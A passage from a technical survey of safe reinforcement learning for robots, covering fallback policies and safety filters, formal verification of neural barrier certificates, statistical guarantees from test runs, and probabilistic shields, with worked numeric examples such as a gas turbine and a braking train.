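*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) similarly divides control between a learner and a fallback policy, called the teacher, and also tests this on a real four-legged robot. The teacher uses a physical model that the system updates as the robot moves. The learner trains on the teacher's actions as well as its own, so it also learns how to recover from each intervention.

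In both studies, the task policy can learn from the real robot's friction, delays and sensor noise. Safety still depends on a fallback policy that engineers derived from a physical model, and this model can be wrong, just as a simulator can. Such a model is also easier to write for a robot's own body than for a wineglass slipping between its fingers. The surgical robot in Recovery RL needed no such model because it learned its fallback policy from its own collisions.

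### Comparing the hardware results

The experiments can't be ranked by failure count because the failures are so different. A drop is easy to recognize, and the robot hand's trials were long enough to estimate a rate. With motion capture, the hand dropped an object about every 12 minutes without the filter and about every 50 minutes with it. In the humanoid and delivery-robot tests, each figure comes from ten short runs, so one collision changes it by ten percentage points. A robot with a substantial failure rate could still complete ten runs without a collision.

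The studies also differ in whether they measured what happens without a filter. Chuang and colleagues did, using identical goals. Derajić did for static obstacles, but not in the hardware tests with moving ones. In a single scenario from those tests, a drone with Derajić's filter avoided five other drones, while two filters of older design each led to a collision. Li's unfiltered results are doubtful, and the 2022 study of legged robots has no unfiltered results from hardware.

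In a control run without the safety filter, researchers have to let failures happen. These are much less damaging with a plastic duck than with a falling humanoid, so the best-controlled evidence tends to come from machines whose failures do little harm.

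## Attempts to prove a learned safety function correct

No number of successful test runs can show that a safety function never makes an error. Formal verification tries to show this with a mathematical proof that covers every state. If it worked for a robot's safety critic, there would be no need to assume that the critic is exact, as SQRL's theorem does.

### Two conditions and an induction

Let S be the set of states that a safety function labels safe, for example all states with a predicted worst margin of at least zero. The proof has to establish two things:

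1. No state in S is a failure state.
2. In every state in S, some action keeps the system in S at the next step, whatever the disturbance.

A set of states S is an invariant safe set if it meets two conditions. First, no state in S is a failure. Second, from every state in S, the agent has an action that keeps the system in S for one step under any disturbance within limits set by an engineer. If the system starts in S, the agent can keep it there indefinitely, because the second condition applies again at every step. Checking single steps is therefore enough to prove that the agent can avoid failure for all time, with no discount factor or limit on the horizon.

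*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the conditions to a critic that scores actions. If the critic accepts at least one action in a state, that state must not be a failure, and every action accepted there must lead to a state where the critic also accepts at least one action. The second condition covers every accepted action because the filter lets the task policy choose any of them.

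Control engineers call a function whose zero level marks the edge of such a set a barrier function, or a barrier certificate when it serves as a proof. If time is continuous, the system cannot leave S without crossing the edge, so the second condition only needs checking there. A system that moves in discrete steps can jump over the edge, so the condition needs checking across the whole set. A system is safe if and only if a certificate exists, according to a standard theorem cited in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026), but finding and checking one is hard.

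### Two candidate sets for the gas turbine

The turbine model used by Hans and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. Each step changes the fuel by at most 0.05 and multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel, though the humming cannot fall below a natural minimum. Since damage means a reward below −1, the first condition requires the chosen step to earn at least −1.

The first candidate for S is "humming at most 0.5". A single step from such a state never causes damage, so the first condition holds. But at fuel 0.95 and humming 0.5, even cutting the fuel to 0.90 raises the humming to 2 · 0.90 · 0.5 = 0.90. Every action from that state leaves the set, so the candidate fails.

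A state can fail the check without being dangerous. At fuel 0.95 and humming 0.30, the best action leads to 0.54, which is also outside the set, yet the turbine can recover from there. At humming 0.5, however, the state is dangerous, since damage follows by the seventh step.

The second candidate is "fuel at most 0.5 and humming at most 7", with a fallback policy that always cuts the fuel. The new fuel is then at most 0.45, and the new humming is at most 2 · 0.45 · 7 = 6.3, so the turbine stays in the set. The reward is lowest when both fuel and humming are as high as the set allows:

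0.45² · (4 − ((2 · 7 − 0.2)/5)²) = −0.73

This is above −1, so the candidate passes. These few lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many states and any number of steps. A humming limit of 7.5 would also pass, with a lowest reward of −0.96, but a limit of 8 would not.

The set also tolerates some disturbance. If an unknown effect increases the humming by as much as 0.5 at every step, the humming stays at or below 6.8 and the lowest reward is −0.99. If the increase can be as much as 0.6, the reward can fall to −1.05 and the proof fails.

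### One wrong state

Training makes a critic's error small on average, but the induction works only if both conditions hold in every state of S. At fuel 0.95, the turbine's true border of viability lies at a humming of about 0.406. A network that put it at 0.41 would be off by less than 1%, but it would accept a state from which damage follows by the ninth step. The agent may well end up in such a state, because high fuel earns more reward.

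More training data does not close this gap. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, point out that an ordinary loss function evaluates the network at finitely many points. Even a loss of zero leaves the states between those points unchecked.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how small the flaw can be. (The papers on FAITH and CARL are different ones, whose first authors are also called Zhang.) The system has two state variables, x and y, and an action u of any size. x changes at the rate x + u, and y at the rate 5y − x. The candidate set is the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, which a network with four neurons can represent exactly.

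Along the edges of the diamond, a strong enough push keeps the state inside. At the top corner, where x is 0 and y is 1, y grows at a rate of 5 whatever the agent does, and the bottom corner has the same problem. A random sample of states would almost never include either corner. If y starts above 0.2 or below −0.2, it moves further from zero until the state leaves the diamond. These starting points make up 64% of the diamond's area, so the failures at the two corners invalidate the guarantee for most of the set.

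### Bounding a network over a whole region

Since a verifier can't try every state, it calculates limits on the network's output over a whole region of states. Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny safety function with one state variable is:

N(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2)

The task is to prove that N is positive for every x from 0 to 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes a range instead of a single number through the network. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.8, so N is at least 0.1 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.7. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that N is positive, even though its true minimum is 0.1. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's output at x = 0 with the second's at x = 1, which cannot occur together.

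Smaller regions give tighter bounds. Cutting the range in half gives a lower bound of −0.2 in each half, and cutting it into quarters gives 0.05 in each, which completes the proof. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier splits a region when the bound is inconclusive and stops when every piece passes or one yields a counterexample.

It can also split on a neuron, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains. If the second neuron is off, N equals 0.1 + x. If it is on, N is exactly 0.3. N is positive in both cases, so two pieces are enough, whereas splitting the range took four.

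Both kinds of splitting can require a great deal of computation. Dividing each state variable's range into four gives about a million pieces for 10 variables and about 5 · 10²¹ for 36, the number in the four-legged robot model that Gameplay Filters uses. A network with M neurons can have up to 2^M on-off combinations. Real networks have far fewer, and a good verifier splits only where necessary, but the computation still grows steeply with size. The second condition is harder to check because the verifier has to bound the network's output after a step of the system's dynamics.

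### Exact solvers and their run times

An exact solver looks for a state that violates one of the conditions, and proves the function correct if it shows that no such state exists. A mixed-integer solver, which Li and colleagues use, represents each undecided neuron with a few inequalities and a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. A satisfiability solver works on an equivalent logical formula.

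General-purpose solvers soon become too slow. Zhang and colleagues tried two of them on a network with one layer of 64 neurons, for a system with two state variables, and neither finished within three hours. Their own method took 2 seconds. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, so the method lists the pieces that the boundary of S passes through and checks each piece and the places where pieces meet.

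Later methods reduce the number of checks. *SEEV* (2024) adds a term to the training loss that favors a simpler edge. For a spacecraft approaching another, this cut the number of pieces from over 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the share of the safe region that the set covered. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that can be checked without listing all the combinations of pieces that meet. It also presents the first method that can prove such a certificate wrong, whereas earlier methods could only fail to prove it right.

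| Method | State variables | Hidden layers | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 2 layers of 512 | 10 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 2 layers of 64 | 3.3 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 3 layers of 32 | 3.9 hours |
| *SEEV* | 6 | 4 layers of 8 | 60 seconds |
| *SEEV* | 8 | 4 layers of 16 | 22 seconds |
| Ren and colleagues | 3 | 2 layers of 96 | 5.5 hours |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 1 layer of 20 | 5.5 hours |
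| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 2 layers of 12 | 8.6 hours |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different systems and computers, but they show that network size is not the main problem. The network in the first row has layers twice as wide as those of SQRL's default critic, yet the check took only ten minutes because the system has just two state variables. Zhang and colleagues name the number of state variables as the most important factor.

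The last row records a disproof. Of the 24 candidate certificates that Ren and colleagues tested, their method proved 17 correct and 7 wrong. The 7 errors are weak evidence of how often trained networks are wrong in general, but finding them is still useful.

### Thousands of state variables, under one condition

In November 2026, Alavi and colleagues reported certificates for far larger systems, including a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Competing methods either did not converge or ran out of memory.

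Alavi and colleagues' method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that raising any state variable now never lowers any of them later. Road traffic is roughly like this, since more cars on one road do not lead to fewer cars on the next. The failure states must also be "upper-closed", meaning that if a certain amount of traffic counts as a failure, more traffic does too. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate.

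If a system is monotone, the worst outcome in a box of states always comes from the corner where every variable is highest, so the verifier only has to query a simulator at that corner. Under mild conditions on how the method divides the state space, the number of queries grows linearly with the number of variables. The method requires knowing that the system is monotone, but not knowing its equations.

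The gas turbine's dynamics are monotone, but its failures are not upper-closed. A humming of 6 means damage at fuel 0.3 but not at fuel 0.5, because more fuel also brings more reward. Robots generally also lack monotone dynamics, since a leg that swings further forward now may be further back a moment later. Alavi and colleagues answer that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their benchmarks include no robots, only traffic, oscillators, power systems, and models from ecology and cell biology.

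### What separates these proofs from a robot

The size of the system is only one obstacle. Apart from the special case of monotone systems, the verified systems have at most eight state variables, while a humanoid robot has dozens of joints, each of which adds two, an angle and a speed.

A more basic obstacle is that the second condition refers to the next state, so checking it requires the rule that produces that state. Li and colleagues call their filter "model-free" because it scores actions directly and needs no model while the robot runs, but their proof still uses the system's equations. For many robots nobody has exact equations, which is often why engineers turned to learning. Even when the equations are known, a learned function can be worthwhile, because checking a proposed set is easier than computing the best one.

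Physical contact and camera input make the equations harder to write. Li and colleagues assume that a small change in the state causes only a limited change in the next state. Contact can violate this assumption, because a foot that just touches a step and one that just misses it lead to very different next states. With camera input, the verifier would need a rule for which images can follow a given image. A learned world model provides such a rule, but the proof then applies to the world model rather than the real environment.

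A proof that starts from a simulator's equations likewise holds only for the simulated robot. Even a tiny mismatch between the simulator and the real robot at each step can add up to a large difference in the risk of failure. The dips below zero in the safety value of Derajić's delivery robot may have been a mild case of this mismatch.

Engineers can treat the mismatch as part of the disturbance and prove safety for every robot within that allowance, but doing so shrinks the set they can prove safe, sometimes to nothing. To tolerate a disturbance of 0.6, the turbine's humming limit has to come down from 7 to about 6.9. Beyond a disturbance of about 0.68, no humming limit passes with the fuel limit at 0.5. If the real effect of the mismatch is larger than the engineer assumed, the proof no longer applies. And if the noise has no upper limit, as in the usual bell-curve model, hardly any set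 can pass, and engineers can only prove a statement about probability.

### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

One way to address the problem of size is to use the verifier during training. After ordinary training, Li and colleagues search for states and actions that violate a condition, raise the critic's danger score there, and repeat until the search finds no more violations. They then check the result with the exact solver and train further on any counterexample it finds.

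The solver would have to establish that some action passes in the next state, which is hard to encode. Li and colleagues therefore train a policy to pick the safest action and check only that one. If that action passes, the requirement is met, but a correct critic may fail the test because the policy did not pick the safest action.

Training on counterexamples can shrink the set of states labeled safe until it is empty. The easiest way to remove a counterexample is to label the state unsafe, but a neighboring state whose only safe action led there may then become a new counterexample. An empty set still passes both conditions because it contains no state that could violate them. This happened to the ordinary network in the experiments, which ended up with no verifiably safe states on any of the four tasks.

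Li and colleagues avoided the collapse with a network that multiplies the outputs of two parts, one that processes the state and one that processes the state and action together. This network had only 2,560 parameters and passed the exact check on all four tasks, which had three to six input variables and included a wheeled vehicle and a simple robot arm. Before the corrections, it had labeled some dangerous states safe in every task. The corrections made the sets more cautious, and on the one task where the researchers compared the result with the exact solution, the verified set was smaller than it could have been.

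Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. Their loss function uses bounds over whole regions instead of the network's output at single points, so a loss of zero proves the function correct without a separate check. Both methods assume that the system's equations are known, and their proofs are only as reliable as those equations.

### Proving the fallback policy safe instead

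Another approach is to leave the network's scores unproved and predict what a fallback policy would do. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, start with small sets of states that engineers have already proved invariant, typically regions around points where the system can rest. Each set has a hand-designed fallback policy. From any other state, their program predicts the system's path under a fallback policy for a fixed time. The state counts as safe if the path avoids failure and ends in one of these sets.

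The turbine's second candidate can serve as such a small set. From fuel 0.95 and humming 0.40, ten successive fuel cuts lead to fuel 0.45 and humming 6.35, which is inside the set, and the reward never falls below −0.94 along the way. This proves that the starting state is safe, although it is far outside the small set. If humming starts at 0.50 instead, the predicted path includes damage, so this fallback can't be used to prove that state safe.

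Rabiee and Safari add a neural network as another fallback policy and train it to reach the small sets from more places. A badly trained network cannot make the system unsafe, because its predicted paths fail the test and the hand-designed policies remain available. As the network improves, the region the agent may explore grows. Oh and colleagues used a similar idea in their filter that simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback policy.

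The program checks the predicted path only at certain moments, so the margin at those moments has to be large enough to cover what happens in between. Rabiee and Safari require at least:

½ · time between checks · highest speed of the system · largest change in margin per unit of movement

With checks every 0.02 seconds, a top speed of 5 m/s and a margin measured as distance, this comes to 5 cm. The guarantee assumes that the system's equations are known exactly and include no randomness, and that small sets have already been proved invariant. The demonstration used an inverted pendulum, so it does not show whether the predictions would be good enough for a machine that touches things.

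### Proofs with numbers filled in at run time

If engineers know the form of the equations but not the numbers in them, they can write a proof that leaves the numbers open. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before a point e. The train is at position x with speed v, and its brakes slow it at a rate B. It is safe as long as:

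x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

The second term is the braking distance. The controller may accelerate at a rate A for one control period T only if the train could still stop afterwards:

x + v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B) ≤ e

An expert uses a proof assistant to prove once that a train whose controller follows this rule never passes e. A learned policy can then drive the train, and the shield overrides any acceleration the rule forbids.

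In the adaptive version, a command u produces an acceleration of θ·u + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The proof uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, so the guaranteed braking rate is θ_low·B − φ_high. As the train moves, the program measures its acceleration and tightens the bounds.

Suppose the brakes have a nominal rate of 1 m/s² and the train travels at 20 m/s. With θ_low = 0.7 and φ_high = 0.1, the reliable rate is 0.6 m/s² and the train has to allow 333 m for braking. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.9 and lower φ_high to 0.05, 235 m is enough. Feng and colleagues require that tightening the bounds can add states to the safe set but never remove any.

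This method addresses the objection that a proof about a simulator does not apply to the machine, because its numbers come from measurements of the machine itself. The expert still supplies the form of the equations. If the brakes lose power as they heat up, θ is no longer constant, and bounds from earlier measurements may be wrong. The method also assumes that the size and distribution of the measurement noise are known. Because an unlucky run of noise can produce a false bound, the method guarantees safety only with high probability. The method would be hard to apply to the wineglass in Chuang and colleagues' robot hand, because nobody has a short list of equations for it with only a few unknown numbers.

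### A certified region of policies

The last reply concerns the task policy, which can lose safe behavior learned on an old task when the agent trains on a new one. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates in advance how far the policy's parameters can move before that can happen.

An engineer supplies a rule that marks each action that could lead to a failure at the next step. The program lists every state in which at least one action is marked. It then looks for the widest possible range around each parameter of the trained policy such that every policy within these ranges ranks an unmarked action highest in every listed state. It proves this with interval bounds over the parameters instead of the states. If a parameter leaves its range during training on the new task, the program resets it to the nearest permitted value.

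The proof needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so it uses the total probability the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability is above k/(k + 1), the most likely action must be safe. For example, with three safe actions and one unsafe action, a total above 3/4 means at least one safe action has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe action has a probability below 1/4.

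Anisimov and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds, with ten runs per method. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and the holes are in different places in the new task. All methods learned the new task perfectly. On the old lake, the agent with unrestricted training then stayed safe in only 10% of episodes on average, and an agent trained with a standard penalty for changing important parameters stayed safe in 60%. SafeAdapt's agent stayed safe in every episode. On a larger 8-by-8 lake, it also stayed safe but did slightly worse on the new task than the unrestricted agent.

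The guarantee covers the old task, but a robot leaving the simulator needs a guarantee for the new one. The guarantee extends to the new task only if every action that can cause a failure there was already marked unsafe in the old task. The new lake did not meet this condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the new holes.

The method also needs a finite list of states and a safe action in each one. Since the rule checks only one step ahead, it would not mark the action that takes the cart on the slope from B to C, where the brakes no longer hold. The proof applies to a policy that always takes its most likely action. PPO, which Anisimov and colleagues use for training, picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so an agent inside the certified region can still fail while it learns.

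## Statistical guarantees from test runs and sampled data

Test runs can put an upper limit on how often a robot fails, though they cannot prove that it will never fail. For example, a test might show with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 1% of trials, under conditions drawn like those in the test. This method does not require equations describing the robot, so engineers can use it on robots that are too complex for formal verification. The guarantee requires many trials and holds only as long as conditions stay like those in the test.

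### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its trials, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. The robot then completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

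The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The 95% confidence means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rates excluded | Time at 10 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% | 100 seconds |
| 300 | above 1% | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 8.3 hours |
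| 3 million | above one in a million | 347 days |

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above 1%. A robot that fails in 0.5% of trials would still have a 22% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. A 1% rate is also high if the trials are short, since at 10 seconds per trial it means a failure about every 17 minutes. The ten successful runs of Derajić's delivery robot are consistent with any failure rate up to 26%.

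### Trials that are not independent

Consecutive trials in one run usually share many conditions. In the robot-hand study, each run of 50 goals used the same object, wrist orientation and calibration, and each goal began with the grasp left over from the previous one. If those conditions are favorable, success is more likely in all 50 trials.

In an extreme case, most of the trials add no information. Suppose a walking robot falls only on certain floors, and the floor changes only between runs. Six runs of 50 trials each, all without a fall, test only six floors, so they count as six trials rather than 300. The limit for six trials is 39%, so the robot could still fall on more than a third of all floors.

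A test of one trained network also doesn't cover other networks trained with the same code. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that some of their fallback policies allowed no mistakes and others allowed many, although the policies differed only in their random seed.

Engineers also can't use failures from a test to improve a policy and then count the same test as evidence for the improved version. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids this. A program trains a policy on a set of simulated scenarios and then tests it on randomly drawn ones. If the policy fails, the program adds the failed scenarios to the training set, trains again and restarts the test. The guarantee applies only to the policy that passes. Repeated attempts still weaken the evidence. If each bad policy has a 5% chance of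 passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass, so engineers who expect many attempts should require a higher confidence level for each test.

### Checking a learned safe set with simulated trajectories

A simulator can provide millions of independent trials. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use one to test a learned safety function. Their function comes from DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation without solving it on a grid. The network predicts the worst margin still to come, and it also provides a fallback policy. The test has four steps:

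1. Choose a cutoff, and let S be the set of states that score above it.
2. Draw N states at random from S.
3. Simulate the fallback policy from each of these states, and count the failures, k.
4. Find the smallest ε that satisfies the inequality below, where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong.

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N, so the left side is the probability of at most k failures if the failure rate is ε. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of S is unsafe. For k = 0, the inequality becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which is the bound for a run with no failures. With 3,000 samples and 95% confidence, the unsafe fraction is at most 0.10% after no failures and at most 0.26% after three.

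An earlier version of the method accepted a set only if no sample failed, so a few isolated errors by the network could force the cutoff up and shrink the set considerably. Lin and Bansal tested a version that allows some failures on a simulation of three cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. Lowering the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

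When there are many samples, requiring greater confidence raises the upper bound on the unsafe fraction only slightly. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, so with 90% confidence, at most 0.021% of the sampled set is unsafe. Reducing the accepted chance of error from 10% to 10⁻¹⁶ raises this bound only to about 0.027%.

The test can't improve a poor safety function, so Lin and Bansal also retrain the network on simulated outcomes, giving more weight to scores that were too optimistic. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, no part of the original safe set met a limit of 0.01%. After retraining, a volume of 0.19 met it. For the three cars, the certified volume grew only from 0.782 to 0.8.

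Lin and Bansal also derive this guarantee from conformal prediction, which uses the errors on a calibration sample to set a range for the next error. Most later work describes the guarantee this way. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes an error bound for the learned margin and keeps only the states whose margin exceeds it. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts the bound from every learned margin, so with a bound of 0.2 m, a margin of 0.5 m becomes 0.3 m. The filter then intervenes earlier but steers in the same direction, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the function's slope. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) applies conformal prediction to safety functions trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores may differ from what their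 fallback policies achieve.

These tests need a simulator with the right dynamics. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a learned model of the dynamics and sets a range for its prediction errors. This gives a region around each predicted path that should contain the true path. If the true path stays within its region with a probability of 95%, and the region is free of failures for 99% of starting states, the probability of a safe run is at least 0.95 · 0.99, or about 94%.

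The guarantee is harder to apply to a working filter, because the agent does not visit states at random. If a network places the gas turbine's border of viability slightly too high, few randomly drawn states will fall in the narrow band it misclassifies. But an agent that keeps the fuel high until the filter stops it could reach that band regularly.

The limit also applies to a single start of the fallback policy. If the policy starts 10,000 times with an independent 0.01% risk of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

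### A guarantee for rooms the robot has not seen

A guarantee about new rooms requires a sample of rooms. Engineers would normally hold some rooms out of training for a final test. PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", lets them train and certify the policy on the same rooms, but the guarantee weakens the more training changes it.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, by Hsu, Ren and colleagues, applies this theory to a four-legged robot that has to reach a target in a furnished room. The robot receives camera images and the distance and direction to the target. Training and deployment together have three stages.

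In the Sim stage, the robot practices in simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture, where collisions do no damage. It learns a task policy, a fallback policy and a worst-margin critic. At first, the fallback policy chooses most or all of the actions and the filter is off. The task policy gradually takes over, and the filter intervenes increasingly often. The task policy also receives a list of random numbers that stays fixed throughout each episode. It is rewarded for behaving differently with different lists, so one list may lead it around the left side of a table and another around the right.

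In the Lab stage, the robot trains in a random sample of rooms like those where it will later work. The filter is now always on, and the network weights are fixed. The program adjusts only how it draws the random numbers, so that it chooses successful behavior more often. In the Real stage, the robot works in new rooms from the same distribution as the Lab rooms.

Let P₀ be the distribution of the random numbers before the Lab stage and P the distribution afterwards. With confidence 1 − β, the expected success rate in new rooms is at least:

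average success in the N Lab rooms − √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N) )

A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the target without a collision. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the Lab stage moved the distribution. It can stay small because only a short list of numbers can change. With β = 0.01, as in the experiments, and a divergence of zero, the formula subtracts 6.6 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and 19.5 for 100. With a divergence of 10, it subtracts 9.7 points for 1,000 rooms. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the formula.

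They state that a useful guarantee takes at least a few hundred rooms, which a university laboratory can't easily provide, so they also simulated the Lab stage, using realistic room layouts and furniture. For the physical test, they chose ten rooms at Princeton that resembled the simulated ones and ran each method three times in each room. The table compares their method with a version of PAC-Bayes training that has no safety filter, and with SQRL, which has no PAC-Bayes guarantee.

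| | With filter | Without filter | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed success rate | 70.1% | 29.7% | none |
| Success in new simulated rooms | 78.6% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| Success on the robot | 23 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Guaranteed collision-free rate | 70.8% | 30.4% | none |
| Collision-free in new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Collision-free on the robot | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

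The filter more than doubled both guaranteed rates, and every measured rate was above its guarantee. However, 30 trials are too few to confirm guarantees of about 70%. Even if the trials were independent, 23 successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above about 60%. Runs in the same room aren't independent, and in one room all three runs with the filter ended before the robot reached its target.

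The theorem also doesn't cover the physical rooms unless they come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that a certificate is still useful if the distribution shifts slightly. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't bound the effect of such a shift. A guaranteed collision-free rate of 70.8% also still allows collisions in up to 29% of runs, which would be unacceptable in a home with children, one of the settings the paper mentions.

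The simulated Lab training is better evidence for the filter itself. The new method had 4 to 77% fewer collisions there than earlier safe-learning methods, depending on the setting. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the worst-margin critic, which can learn from near misses. Skipping the Sim stage raised collisions in the Lab by 11 to 65%, and skipping the Lab stage raised the share of unsuccessful runs in new environments by 8 to 16%.

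### Shields computed from estimated probabilities

Samples can also show how the environment responds to each action. A program can then compute a shield, a safety filter derived from a model of the environment. If the model contains only the most likely value of each probability, an error in one of them can make the shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield that is safe for every model compatible with the samples:

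1. A simulator tries every action in every state many times, and the program counts the next states.
2. For each possible transition, the program computes an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence.
3. For each state, it computes the lowest failure probability the agent can achieve if every transition probability takes the worst value allowed by its interval.
4. The agent then learns its task with a risk budget, and the shield refuses choices whose worst-case risk exceeds what is left of it.

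For the third step, with W(s) for the worst-case failure probability, the program uses a Bellman equation. W is 1 in failure states, and elsewhere:

W(s) = min over a of max over the allowed probabilities of E[W(s′)]

Suppose the agent may fail with a probability of at most 10%, and an action led to an unviable state in 5 of 100 samples. The 95% interval for that transition runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the shield blocks the action. With 50 cases in 1,000 samples, the interval narrows to between 3.7% and 6.5%, and the shield allows it. If the action does not lead to an unviable state, the agent's remaining allowed failure probability is 3.7%, because 0.065 + 0.935 · 0.037 is about 0.10. The shield will therefore block the same action a second time. A fixed threshold of 10% would allow it at every step, however much risk added up.

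The intervals have to be wider because they must all hold at once. If a transition never occurs in 300 samples, a single 95% interval puts its probability at no more than 1.2%. Splitting the permitted 5% chance of error across 10,000 transitions raises that limit to 4.2%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its risk limit during and after learning, provided that the intervals contain the true probabilities. As the number of samples increases, the best reward possible under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield can't always be safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged, which may seem to conflict with these results.

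Suppose an agent has an equal chance of entering either of two rooms, each room has one action that leads to certain failure, and the allowed probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always fails. A shield that checks only the current room can't distinguish these policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by having the agent divide its allowed risk between the possible next states in advance.

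The experiments used simple simulated environments, including grid worlds, a data buffer and versions of Pacman. The shields covered at most 4,950 states, and the simulator provided between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. For a grid with 225 states and five actions, 20,000 samples each would come to 22.5 million. A robot with 20 joint measurements, each divided into ten ranges, has 10²⁰ possible states. Visiting each one once at 50 steps per second would take more than 60 billion years.

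The shield can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In Pacman, it tracks only the player and the ghost, which takes 4,624 states, and omits the coins, which have up to 2²⁸ arrangements. This helps less with a walking robot, where nearly every joint can affect whether it falls.

In the experiments, the robust shields stayed within their risk limits, while shields based on the most likely probabilities often exceeded them when there were few samples. The robust shields initially earned less reward, and in a version of Pacman where the player can slip, small samples weren't enough to build one. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes in each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 6.4%, so the guarantee depends on the proof.

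A real robot can't be put in an arbitrary state on demand. So in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the samples while the agent learns its task, and by default recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield blocks an action if its estimated risk of failure within the next 100 steps is above 5%. If every action is above that limit, the shield allows those whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

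The five environments had 202 to 2,000 states. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. Without a shield, the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes, and with the default shield it never failed. But when the shield looked only 75 steps ahead, the policy again failed in 40.1% of episodes. In another environment, where one aircraft has to avoid another, the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes even with the default shield, often because no action met the 5% limit.

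The default method for estimating probabilities doesn't provide a guarantee from a finite number of samples. Brorholt and colleagues also tested a method that does, but it needed more data and was sometimes still too imprecise to be useful. Also, 5% of the agent's actions during training are random and bypass the shield, because an agent that never leaves the permitted region can't learn that other actions are safe.

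### When deployment differs from the tests

All these guarantees cover only the conditions that the samples came from. Suppose testing bounds the failure rate at ε, but a share η of the conditions in deployment did not occur in the test. The failure rate can then be as high as about ε + η. If ε is one in a million and 0.1% of deployment conditions are new, the possible failure rate is about a thousand times higher than ε.

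The effect is smaller if deployment only changes how often familiar conditions occur. If no condition is more than ten times as common as in the test, the failure rate is at most ten times the original limit. In both cases, engineers have to know the size of the change in advance, and they can't work it out from the test data. The effects of a small mismatch in the dynamics can also build up over many steps.

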